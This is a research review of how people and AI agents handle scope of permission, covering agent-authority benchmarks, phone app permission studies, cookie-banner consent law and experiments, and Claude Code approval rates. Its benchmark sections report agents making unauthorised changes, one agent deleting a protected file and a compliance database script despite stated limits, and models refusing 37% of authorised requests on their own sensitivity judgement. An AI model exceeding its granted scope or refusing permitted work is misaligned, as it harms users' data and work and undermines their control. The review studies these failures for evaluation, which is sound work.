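This criticism of what the miss rate measures is largely right. The miss rates of 54% to 93% in Yang and colleagues' first test mostly show how often checkers failed to guess a hidden rule, rather than how badly they read the words. Some hidden rules are easier to guess than others. Even without instructions, a sensible assistant would hesitate before deleting a colleague's work, as an agent would be expected to under agency law. It would have much less reason to suspect that the user meant only one software component.

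Despite this objection, the approvals can do harm. A user who intended the narrower meaning loses the files if the checker approves the deletion.

Researchers can test how closely a benchmark's answers match other people's judgement. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and counts any change the user didn't authorise. Three outsiders, who didn't know the benchmark's answers, judged whether 106 possible changes were authorised. There was no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. In the six disagreements, the benchmark had flagged a change that the majority considered authorised.

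On that evidence, a strict answer key usually matches people's judgment when they agree with each other, but they didn't agree on about a quarter of the changes. These were office tasks, so the proportion could differ for the technical tasks in AmPermBench.

The measured rate of unauthorised changes also depends on the standard. Eleven models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of SABench runs under the strict standard. The rate falls to 13.3% if extra changes to an object the user had already authorised don't count, and to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count. The models rank in a similar order under each standard, so such benchmarks are more reliable for comparing agents than for stating how often agents exceed their authority.

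Agents can ask about an unclear permission instead of guessing. SABench instructed every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, the model changed something before asking. In a follow-up with three models, a firmer instruction to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing an object the user hadn't named cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%. It also reduced how often the models achieved the user's goal, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

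### Statements taken from the answer key

Another objection to the improvement is that Yang and colleagues derived their scope statements from the same reference answers they used to label the actions. Eight statements covered all the tasks. Together with the original requests, they reproduced every label, so a checker that followed them correctly would have had a perfect score.

The researchers acknowledge this. Earlier failures had left it in doubt whether checkers could apply a complete rule. Their result shows that checkers can when given one, but not that users would write such rules. Someone cleaning up branches might remember to exclude colleagues' branches but forget to mention the server.

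In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 23 models with fuller descriptions of 23 general rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 wrote examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, without seeing the test cases or their labels. With Claude's examples, all 23 models caught more violations. A model called Jev 1.14 missed 1.8% of violations, down from 10.7%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company developing an approval tool for coding agents.

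This is not fully independent of the answers, because the models that wrote the examples had read the rulebook that governed the labelling, and Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled the cases. As Beno notes, the fuller texts contain boundaries that the labellers used and the short definitions omitted. The study does show that a description can help with cases its writer had not seen, but the descriptions cover general policies, not what a user meant by a particular request.

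A scope might come from a list of permissions that the organisation already keeps. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request and documents, but one fact about authority differs. For example, a user asks for a client's files, and the session's list of permissions includes access to them in only one of the scenarios. A model passes only if it acts in the authorised case and refrains in the other.

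Without the list or a label showing who wrote each document, the models could not distinguish the cases and passed 5.8% of pairs by chance. With both, they passed 49%, a large improvement but a much smaller one than Yang and colleagues found. The models still failed to carry out 37% of authorised requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, even though the list permitted the user to have it. A model can therefore also be too restrictive despite a stated scope, when it applies its own idea of what should be off limits.

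### A remedy or only a cue?

Qu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that stating the scope reduces out-of-scope actions, but they draw different conclusions. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent whose prompt states the scope stops working out limits for itself and starts "pattern-matching declaration text". A benchmark that includes such statements would then make agents look more careful than they are. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) repeats this interpretation. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the scope to make automatic approval more reliable.

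The disagreement matters mainly when a user's statement leaves something out, because an agent given a complete statement stays within its limits either way. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete only the user's own files and forgets to mention databases. An agent that understood the reason for the limit would also leave a colleague's database alone, while one that only matched the sentence against each action might delete it.

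Removing the sentence can't show whether the agent fully understood the rule, because even an agent that did would break it more often once it no longer knew the rule existed.

In Yang and colleagues' test, checkers given a scope statement blocked fewer authorised actions, so they must have used the statement's content to tell one action from another. If it had worked only as a general warning, they would have become more cautious about everything and blocked more authorised actions.

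Strong models also seem to respond to what a statement means and not just to its exact words. When Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and files in the examples with general descriptions, the ten strongest models caught almost exactly as many violations as before. Six weaker models caught 2 to 10 percentage points fewer, so they may depend more on familiar terms. In a pilot study, *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents the same limits either as a short casual message or as a formal document with numbered sections, and found no significant difference in how often the agents broke them.

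Even so, stating a limit explicitly doesn't always work. In one OverEager-Bench run, the prompt said what was out of scope, and a file in the folder carried a "do not delete" notice. OpenHands, running GLM-4.6, deleted that file and a database script that the organisation had to keep for legal compliance.

A more direct test would give agents and checkers an incomplete statement and see how they handle the cases it leaves out. Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or incorrect statements, which are probably the kind users would write most often.

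## What phone users understand of app permissions

People who grant a permission may not foresee everything it covers, and when the permission is written in prose, there is often no agreed answer to check their understanding against. Phone permissions are easier to study because the operating system enforces a machine-checkable scope. The person granting the permission sees only a few words, such as "Allow this app to access your contacts?" Researchers can ask people what those words allow and compare their answers with what the system permits.

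### Attention, comprehension and decision

Someone who accepts a permission may not have looked at it, may have looked without understanding it, or may have understood it and agreed. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) measured attention, comprehension and decisions separately, because a failure at one step makes the later ones irrelevant. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and users had to accept all of them or cancel.

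The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online, then observed and interviewed 25 others. To measure attention, they asked survey respondents what they had looked at before their last download. In the laboratory, they had people install a coupon app while thinking aloud, then asked what the final page had shown. They measured comprehension with a quiz and by having people explain the permissions of an app on their own phone. To measure the effect on decisions, they asked whether permissions had ever stopped people from installing an app.

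| | Online survey | Laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions | 4 of 24 looked (17%), and 10 more knew the list existed |
| Comprehension | 8 of 302 answered all three quiz questions correctly (3%) | On average, people correctly explained 39% of an app's permissions |
| Decision | 57% said they had rejected an app over its permissions | 5 of 25 could describe such a case in detail (20%) |

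The gap between 57% and 20% suggests that people overstate how often they act on permissions. Refusing an app doesn't prove that someone understands permissions. Of the five people who could describe a refusal, one explained none of their app's permissions correctly and another explained two out of seven. Only two of the 25 participants knew about permissions, understood them reasonably well and had acted on them.

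One quiz question was about the permission "directly call phone numbers", which appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly said that it let an app place phone calls, but 32% said that it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, which is a reasonable reading of the heading. In the interviews, Felt and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to the broad heading than to the specific text below it.

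The 3% figure understates people's understanding, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. Of the individual answers, 21% met that standard and 53% included at least one right option. The researchers themselves wrote the camera question assuming that camera access didn't cover existing photos, but later discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission.

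People also had trouble telling what an app couldn't do. Felt and colleagues asked the 25 participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, and only nine answered correctly. Of the 21 whose app lacked that permission, 11 thought it could. One of them, who had some experience developing Android apps, reasoned that other permissions on the list probably included texting. To rule this out, he would have needed to know that Android had a separate permission for texting.

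In *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012), Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues interviewed 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle. Many said they read or at least skimmed the permission screens, but none could correctly explain all ten permissions the researchers showed them. One of the ten was "read phone state and identity", which lets an app detect calls and read numbers that identify the phone. A participant guessed that "identity" might mean the phone company and added, "Hopefully not like who you are."

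These interviews are weaker evidence about attention than Felt and colleagues' observations, because the interviewees were describing their own habits. But they suggest why someone might not read permissions closely. All 20 believed or hoped that Android screened apps before offering them, which it didn't do at the time.

Benton, Camp and Garg ran two online experiments for *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*. They found that permission requests were ineffective, even with an additional text warning, but that an app's download count strongly affected whether people installed it.

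### Asking at the moment of use

Since 2012, iPhones have asked for permission while an app is running, and Android adopted this approach in 2015. Each request covers one permission group, which is a set of related permissions such as reading and saving contacts. The user can refuse the request and keep the app. The request is hard to overlook because it interrupts the user, and its timing can suggest what the permission is for. For example, a request for the camera makes sense just after someone taps a button to take a photo.

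Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warn in *Android Permissions Remystified* that people who face too many requests in harmless situations may get used to them and approve everything. There were signs of this under the old system too. Three of the participants who ignored the list in Felt and colleagues' laboratory study said they used to read such lists but had stopped.

For *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 Americans on their own phones for six weeks and questioned them right after they made decisions. Participants granted 84% of permission requests. They refused 23% of microphone requests but only 10% of calendar requests. A main reason for either decision was whether they thought the app should need the permission, which means that many people at least considered the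 request.

Right after granting a permission, participants were comfortable with their choice 90% of the time. In a survey at the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions the researchers asked about. The difference doesn't show that they changed their minds, because the final survey also covered permissions they had granted before the study. It also described the access in concrete terms. For example, it asked how people would feel about the app "knowing who is calling you" instead of naming the phone permission. Some of the discomfort may therefore have come from learning what they had allowed.

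A larger study from the University of Toronto recorded 36,095 permission decisions by 1,780 people in 10 countries. Cao (2020), in *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors, Expectations*, reports that participants' predictions of which permissions an app would request were wrong 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the permission. The published version, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), found that people were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected.

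Asking for a permission when the app needs it seems to help people judge whether the request fits the app. But someone can decide that a messaging app should have access to contacts without knowing what that access includes.

### What people infer from the system's short text

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, surveyed 359 people to test what they knew about app permissions. About half had Android phones and half had iPhones. Each person saw requests for four randomly chosen permission groups and selected what an app could do once it had each permission. The options included every correct answer, some incorrect ones, "None of these" and "I don't know".

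Twenty-two people, or 6.1%, got all four questions completely right. Another 28% chose no wrong options but missed some right ones, so they thought the permissions were narrower than they are. The remaining 66% chose at least one thing that a permission doesn't allow. The table shows some common errors among Android users.

| Android's description | Error | Share who made it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
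| "make and manage phone calls" | Not realising that the app can read the phone's unique ID | 76% | Too narrow |
| "access your contacts" | Not realising that the app can save new contacts | 67% | Too narrow |
| "take pictures and record video" | Thinking that the app can view existing pictures and videos | 41% | Too broad |
| "access your phone call logs" | Thinking that the app can read contacts | 39% | Too broad |

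The first error comes more from an omission in the description than from misreading. "Make and manage phone calls" doesn't mention that an app can read an ID, which it can use to track the user, and the user can't infer this from the words. People who overestimated what the permissions allow were adding things that seemed related, much as Felt and colleagues' respondents inferred credit card charges from a heading about money.

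As in the earlier quiz, the main figure counts only completely correct answers. On average, about 38% of people answered correctly for an Android permission group, ranging from 8% for contacts to 80% for location. Shen and colleagues suggest that people find groups with more permissions harder to understand. The correlation in their data was in that direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

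In a second survey, Shen and colleagues asked 1,200 people whether they would grant permissions to three fictional apps, then tested their understanding. People who understood a permission were less likely to grant it in five of six comparisons, and three of those differences were significant. For example, 56% of iPhone users who understood calendar access would give it to a ride-sharing app, compared with 66% of those who didn't. Understanding may make people more careful, or careful people may know more about permissions.

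Clearer text seems to help. An iPhone request for location includes the option "Allow only while in use", which implies that "Always allow" covers times when the app is in the background. In the first survey, 83% of iPhone users understood this. Shen and colleagues contrast that with a 2013 finding, for requests without such wording, that only 17% of users knew background apps could have the same access as an app in use. The two groups differed, and people may have learned about background access in other ways, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the wording. But the difference is large, and the added words describe what people had misunderstood.

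The second survey also tested additional messages, but only for their effect on decisions. After making an initial choice, each person saw one positive or negative message and chose again. Some messages concerned what the app would do with its access, and others concerned its reputation. People rated information about background access as the most helpful and the share of other users who had granted the permission as the least helpful. That share doesn't explain what the permission covers. Yet when told that only 10% had granted it, between 29% and 58% of those who had initially agreed changed their minds, depending on the app and phone.

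### What developers' written reasons do

Developers can add their own reason to a permission request. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues tested such reasons on 473 people, using mock-ups of 30 apps (*Explanation Beats Context*, 2021). They varied whether the app gave a reason and whether it asked at launch or when it needed the access. Every reason began with "This app requires access to your", followed by the type of access and a purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops.

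A written reason multiplied the odds of granting permission, meaning the ratio of grants to refusals, by 2.73. People granted about 74% of requests made at launch without a reason, and multiplying those odds by 2.73 raises the rate to about 89%. They granted 92% of requests that gave a reason and appeared at the moment of use. The Toronto study found a similar effect outside the laboratory, where people denied requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one.

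Giving a reason also made people feel better informed, raising their score by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale when the app asked at launch. But the scale measured agreement with statements such as "I made a well-informed choice", and Elbitar and colleagues didn't test whether participants knew what the permission covered. When they asked participants to recall the reasons, 49% of the answers were at least partly correct and 45% were unrelated to what the person had seen. The effect on decisions persisted among participants who recalled at least one reason, so inattention doesn't explain it.

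The reasons real apps give for requesting permissions are often less clear and specific than those in this experiment. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2018) examined 83,244 Android apps for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Android Runtime-Permission Rationale Messages* and found reasons in the files of 23.8% of them. Depending on the permission group, 23% to 77% of the reasons added no information to the system's standard text.

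Some of the reasons apps gave for requesting permissions were also misleading. Liu and colleagues found at least 139 apps whose stated reasons for phone access covered only the most basic permission in the group, although the apps had requested others too. Many radio apps, for example, gave pausing the radio during incoming calls as their only reason, but also requested permission to make calls. The researchers found these messages by searching the apps' files, so users may not have seen all of them.

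Many users don't know who writes these reasons. In Shen and colleagues' survey, 47.5% of iPhone users thought the reasons came from the phone's system, and another 7.2% weren't sure. In Elbitar and colleagues' experiment, 37% of participants made the same mistake. They may have trusted a developer's claim as much as they would trust a neutral description.

It is less clear whether the content of a reason matters. In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) report an iPhone experiment in which people approved requests more often when given a reason. According to Liu and colleagues, the experiment showed no significant relationship between the reasons' content and approval rates, but it used only one fake app and had limited feedback from users.

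There is good evidence that a plain sentence persuades people, but much less that it informs them about scope, perhaps because developers' reasons describe a purpose, while a permission covers every use the system allows. Someone who reads that a radio app needs phone access to pause during calls may learn something true and still not realise that the app can make calls. The iPhone's location option, by contrast, describes the scope itself.

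Persuasion isn't always harmful, since a reason may lead someone to allow a feature they would have wanted all along. To distinguish such cases from mere compliance, researchers could show people true, empty and misleading reasons for the same request, then test what they think the permission covers. Elbitar and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because all the reasons they used were informative.

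### What people later believe they have allowed

Even a well-understood permission is easy to forget. For *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) installed a monitoring app on the phones of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks. On average, participants had 99 apps and had granted them about 304 permissions in total. The monitoring app regularly asked whether a certain app currently had a certain permission, and the researchers compared the answers with the phone's settings.

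| Actual setting | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted (2,153 questions) | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Denied (2,242 questions) | 34% | 31% | 36% |

When people gave a definite answer, they were right 70% of the time about permissions they had granted and 53% of the time, little better than chance, about those they had denied. The most worrying errors for privacy are the 21% in which people believed an app had no access when it did.

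Prange and colleagues also asked about 440 occasions when participants had granted a permission. Participants could choose more than one reason. The most common, chosen 227 times, was wanting to use a feature, but they also chose "The app asked for it" 117 times and "I didn't think about it" 106 times.

Most of the users in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) nevertheless believed that granting a permission was their choice and their responsibility, and many of the developers agreed. Yet some of those developers had requested several permissions because they were confused about what each one covered, so users were taking responsibility for permissions that the developers themselves didn't always understand.

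### What carries over to AI agents

People using agents are likely to repeat some of the errors that phone users made in these studies. The phone users relied on a prominent heading and paid less attention to the specific text below it. In a coding agent's approval prompt, a description such as "Run the test suite" could also distract the user from the broader command pattern they may be about to allow.

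Reasons may also persuade people to grant permissions to agents, perhaps more effectively than on phones. An agent can write a new reason for each request and fit it to what the user has just said, while a phone developer writes one for everybody. The phone research suggests that a prompt should describe what the user is about to allow, such as "This also lets the agent delete branches on the server", as well as why the agent is requesting it.

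It is probably even harder to know what an agent can't do than what a phone app can't do. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and Felt and colleagues considered that too many for anyone to remember. An agent that can run commands has no comparable list, because what it can do depends on the user's account and on every program it can start.

The findings about attention apply less well when the user writes the permission, because someone who types "clean up my old branches" has seen the sentence. They may still misjudge its scope, but their task is to predict how a model will interpret their words rather than to interpret a phone company's wording.

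This also makes comprehension harder to measure. Shen and colleagues could mark an answer wrong because Android defines what each permission group covers. The request about branches has no such definition, and a model may interpret it differently from one run to the next. Researchers could adapt Prange and colleagues' method by asking users which branches the agent may delete and comparing their answers with what it deletes over repeated runs. That would measure how well people predict the agent's behavior, but not whether the agent does what they want.

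## What cookie banners show about consent to written purposes

Phone permissions give an app access to a kind of data and mostly leave the purpose to the app's developer, whereas websites use cookie banners to ask people to agree to the purposes themselves. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser and can read later, for example to keep the visitor logged in or to recognise them for advertising. Websites often ask first-time visitors in Europe to accept cookies for purposes such as "analytics" or "personalised advertising".

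Cookie banners are a close precedent for prose permissions. A visitor reads a purpose in ordinary language and clicks a button, software turns the click into a code, and other companies' programs act on the code without processing the written purpose. Claude Code does something similar when it shows the description "Run the test suite" and saves a command pattern. Websites write the purposes on their banners, while people often write their own instructions to an agent, so the banner research applies most directly when an agent or its developer writes the text and the user only accepts it.

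### The European standard for consent

Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a website needs a visitor's consent before it stores or reads anything on their device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service they have requested. Remembering a shopping cart counts as necessary, but advertising doesn't. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what someone wants, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. A company that relies on consent must also be able to show that the person gave it, which is one reason to store the person's answer.

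In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a 2013 German online lottery run by Planet49. Entrants typed their names and addresses above two checkboxes. The first, for consent to advertising from "certain sponsors and cooperation partners", was empty, and entrants had to tick it to take part. A link led to a list of 57 companies, and unless entrants opted out of enough of them one by one, Planet49 could choose up to 30 for them. The second box, for consent to cookies that would record the entrant's behaviour on advertisers' websites, was already ticked.

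The German court had asked about the second box. The Court of Justice ruled that a tick placed there by the company isn't consent, because consent requires active behaviour. If someone leaves the tick in place, nobody can establish whether they agreed to the text or even noticed it. Planet49 also argued that pressing the button to enter the lottery was enough. The Court rejected this because a person must consent specifically to that use of their data, and a company can't infer consent from their wish to do something else.

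The judgment also requires that the information let people easily work out the consequences of consenting. In this case, that included how long the cookies would operate and whether other companies could access them. An accurate text can still fail this requirement. The Court didn't decide whether consent is "freely given" when a company makes it a condition of entering a lottery, because the German court hadn't asked.

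### The same words in different layouts

Even an active click may reveal little about whether someone accepts what the text describes. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one of three experiments, some visitors saw a list of categories, such as analytics, social media and marketing, with the optional boxes empty, while others saw the same list with every box ticked. The researchers also obtained records from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites. Among people who either accepted or declined everything, the table shows the share who accepted.

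| | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| About 2,000 sites using Cookiebot | 5.59% of 1,135,090 | 98.84% of 1,988,681 |

On the German site, only two people accepted everything when the boxes were empty. Both versions had the same wording and the site assigned visitors to them in rotation, so the difference must come from the layout. The Cookiebot figures are weaker evidence of cause because each website chose its own design, but they suggest that the German site wasn't unusual.

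These percentages leave out the many visitors who ignored the banner. Of all visitors, about 30% on mobile and 10% on desktop accepted all the ticked boxes. The banner's position also affected whether people responded. In another of the experiments, 37.1% of visitors interacted with a banner at the bottom left of the screen, but only 2.9% interacted with a narrow bar at the top.

Pre-ticked boxes clearly breach EU law, but layouts that require a click can also influence people. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent notices to the sites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but in 93% of interactions they never went past the first. They consented to a particular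 selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and the researchers had asked them to answer according to their preferences, so conditions were fairly favourable for careful choices.

Listing purposes or companies on the first page of a cookie banner lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 percentage points. The list gave people both more to read and more to choose from, so the result doesn't show whether the wording or the layout caused the drop. People may have objected to what they read, or they may have found it easier to reject everything than to go through a long list.

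Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 popular British sites in September 2019, just before the *Planet49* judgment. Only 11.8% met three basic conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing took no more clicks than accepting, and no optional box was ticked in advance. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere. The figures are too old to show how well sites comply today.

### What people remember agreeing to

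Layout can also affect whether people know what they have just accepted. For *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (2019), Machuletz and Böhme asked 150 computer science students in Austria and Germany to search for a flight on a mock website. The site first showed a cookie dialog. One group saw three purposes ("statistics", "comfort" and "personalization") and a bright yellow button labeled "Select all and confirm". A control group saw the same purposes without that button. A few minutes later, the students had to say which purposes they had accepted.

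| | With "Select all and confirm" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all three purposes | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| Correctly recalled what they had accepted | 73.5% | 90.0% |

Among the 27 students in the first group who clicked the yellow button, only 55.6% recalled their choice correctly. Offering fewer purposes didn't solve the problem, since 60.9% of a third group, which saw the button with a single purpose, answered correctly. Across the two groups that had the button, 19 of the 55 students who clicked it had also ticked at least one box, although the button accepted everything regardless of which boxes were ticked.

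Students who had seen three purposes and the yellow button regretted their choice more once they learned what the website had recorded. Their average regret score rose from 2.30 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, while the control group's rise of 0.16 points wasn't statistically significant. This suggests at least some of them had agreed to more than they wanted.

The experiment tested whether students remembered the labels, not whether they understood them. A student could correctly remember accepting "comfort" without knowing what a website does with data for that purpose, and only 8.7% opened the explanation provided. Recall is still a useful minimum test, because people who don't know which purposes they accepted can hardly judge whether a company has kept to them. Agent developers could run the same test by asking users, shortly after an approval, which standing permissions they gave.

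### Does the wording matter too?

Utz and colleagues' remaining experiment kept the layout fixed and changed a few words. Some of its 32,225 visitors read that the site "uses cookies", and others that it "collects your data". More people responded when the banner mentioned cookies, but the effect was only 0.08 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The effect of pre-ticking and highlighting was 0.50 in the experiment on choices. Adding a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

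Wording could still matter more than this experiment suggests. Every version had empty boxes, and at most 0.1% of visitors accepted all the categories, so no wording could have reduced acceptance much further. The researchers also left the descriptions of the purposes unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether clearer descriptions would help people understand what they are accepting.

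Many real banners have plenty of room for improvement. Santos, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, analysed the text of 407 banners from popular English-language sites. They derived six requirements from European law, such as specific purposes and plain language, and concluded that 89% of the banners broke at least one. The purposes failed in several ways:

- **No purpose.** One banner in five gave no reason for using data.
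- **A vague purpose.** Banners often said that cookies improve the "user experience", without explaining how. This could mean fitting a page to the screen or recording what someone reads in order to recommend more.
- **Several purposes in one phrase.** To "derive insights about the audiences who saw ads and content" combines analytics, advertising and profiling.
- **Different names for one purpose.** Advertising also appeared as "marketing", "tailored ads" and "promotional offers", so people might not realise that two sites were asking for the same thing.

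Improving the user experience was the most common purpose. It appeared in 61% of the banners that gave any purpose, or about half of all 407, though the paper's abstract applies the 61% to all of them. Flattering terms, such as "the best possible web experience", appeared in 30% of the banners that gave a purpose, mainly in claims about the user experience. Santos and colleagues consider such language a form of pressure because it draws attention away from less welcome uses like targeted advertising.

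The 89% figure depends on the researchers' interpretation of the law, and no court reviewed the banners. The researchers also read only the first page of each banner, so some sites may have explained more on a second page. But Nouwens and colleagues' experiment showed that people rarely look past the first page, so an explanation on the second would inform few of them.

### How people read the names of purposes

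For *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (2023), Kyi, Mhaidli and colleagues interviewed 23 people in the UK and Ireland about how they interpreted six common purposes for using data. Participants first saw only the names of the purposes and said what they thought would happen to their data. They then read several published descriptions of each one. Everyone correctly understood "personalised advertising", but participants disagreed about what the other five names meant.

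| Name of purpose | What it usually covers | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly necessary | Cookies the site needs to work | Necessary for the company, or a catch-all that might include advertising |
| Performance and functionality | Improving the service and remembering choices | Targeted advertising |
| Statistics and analytics | Analysing how people use the site | Sending people marketing |
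| Advertising | Showing generic ads | Showing personalised ads |
| Personalised content | Choosing content from a profile of the user | Personalised advertising |

Almost all participants took "advertising" to mean personalised ads, probably because those are what they usually see online, so they thought this permission was broader than it was. "Strictly necessary" leaves out whom the cookies are necessary for, and one participant asked, "Necessary for who?"

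Some of these answers may reflect distrust rather than misunderstanding. Many participants believed that companies secretly used data for advertising, whatever their stated purpose. Someone who says that "statistics" means advertising may understand the word but expect the company to ignore it. Kyi and colleagues cite research showing that some websites do use supposedly essential cookies for advertising, so that expectation isn't always wrong. Studies of agents will have the same problem if they ask people what an agent will do and treat the answers as interpretations of the permission.

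Longer descriptions didn't reliably make a purpose's meaning clear. Participants often thought that different companies' descriptions of the same purpose referred to different things, partly because the examples varied. They also complained that most descriptions left out what they wanted to know, including how long a company would keep their data and how to have it deleted. Telling users how long their data will be kept is close to what the Court of Justice required in *Planet49*.

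With only 23 interviews, the study can show which readings occur but not how common they are. It also didn't test whether better descriptions improve understanding. Kyi and colleagues report that an earlier study by Bouma-Sims and others found no significant improvement in comprehension when definitions were available, and that few people read them. Clear names may therefore help more than clear explanations, because people often read only the name.

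### From standard sentences to a consent string

Even a website that names its purposes clearly can have trouble passing users' answers on to hundreds of advertising companies. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, created the Transparency and Consent Framework to solve this problem. The framework provides standard text for each purpose, such as "Store and/or access information on a device". According to SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* (2025), the user's preferences then become a string of letters and characters, which advertising platforms and data brokers receive so they know what the user has accepted or refused.

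Suppose a visitor lets companies measure how well their ads perform but doesn't let them build a profile for personalised ads. The string records a yes for the first purpose and a no for the second. An advertiser's program can check those entries without interpreting any prose. Within the framework, each entry always goes with the same standard text, so one purpose doesn't have several names. Santos and colleagues recommend standardising purposes for much the same reason.

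But using the same code doesn't ensure that people understand it the same way. Kyi and colleagues cite a list that includes the device-storage sentence as an example of options so narrow that they overwhelm people. The number of companies is another obstacle. Nouwens and colleagues found a median of 315 partners among the British sites that listed them. The descriptions of those partners, where sites provided them, averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

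The string may also not match what the user chose. Nouwens and colleagues report early results from an audit by Matte, Bielova and Santos, in which 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the user had made a choice. In a closer review of 560 sites, 54% had at least one violation in how they determined, requested or respected consent. A program cannot detect a false "yes" from the string alone, so it can apply the recorded permission correctly and still act without the person's consent.

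In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier, such as the address of the user's device, and so identify the user. The court also ruled that an organisation like IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for processing the string, even without direct access to the data, if the organisation influences the processing for its own purposes. That responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what advertisers or websites later do with the user's preferences.

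The case then returned to Belgium, where the data protection regulator had fined IAB Europe €250,000 in 2022. In May 2025, the Market Court in Brussels annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds but endorsed its reasoning and confirmed the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The court rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for data processing done entirely within the protocol for auctioning advertising space. According to DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025), the main finding was that the framework's use of the string doesn't fully comply with the GDPR.

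Both sides claimed some success. IAB Europe (2025) said the court had annulled the decision and confirmed the association's "limited role". The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, wrote in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court had annulled only three points and upheld every infringement they had presented. The case concerned version 2.0 of the framework, so it doesn't settle whether later versions comply. But it shows that standard sentences and a precise code aren't enough to make consent valid.

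### Signals that a browser sends

An alternative is to let people state their preferences once and have their browser pass them on. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, was an early attempt at this. Websites used it to publish machine-readable policies listing what data they collected, why, and who would receive it. Machuletz and Böhme explain that a companion language let users write rules about what they would accept, which software could compare with a website's policy. Microsoft supported P3P in its browsers, but it never became widespread. Nouwens and colleagues attribute this partly to its complexity for website owners and partly to the lack of regulatory pressure on browser makers. P3P also depended on websites describing their practices honestly, since comparing a policy with a user's rules can't show whether the policy is true.

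Do Not Track was much simpler, with a single signal asking websites not to track the user. Websites could ignore it, and Utz and colleagues say relying on sites to respect it hasn't worked. Nouwens and colleagues therefore argue that browser settings need to be legally binding.

Global Privacy Control is a similar signal, which requests that a website not sell the user's data or share it for certain kinds of advertising. It has legal force in some places, including California, where businesses covered by the state's privacy law must treat it as a valid opt-out. A California law signed in October 2025 also requires browser makers to offer, from 1 January 2027, a setting that sends such a signal. In the EU, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would require websites to respect machine-readable choices sent by browsers, with an exception for media companies. The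 proposal is not binding unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

A general refusal is easier to express in this way than general consent. A browser can refuse all tracking for advertising without interpreting each website's purposes. But under the European standard, consent must be specific, so the browser would need to determine what each website would use the data for and whether the user's earlier choice covers it. That requires either a shared list of purposes, as in P3P and the advertising industry's framework, or software that interprets each website's prose on the user's behalf.

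## What people approve when an AI agent asks

An agent that can't tell what a permission covers can describe its next action and ask the user to approve it. As with phone permissions, a click on "Yes" is evidence of consent only if the user noticed, understood and judged the request. Doing all three is harder with coding agents, which may ask dozens of times in one session, sometimes about commands the user has never seen.

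### Users approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company thinks this suggests many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of them, so the rate doesn't show whether users are inattentive or actually agree.

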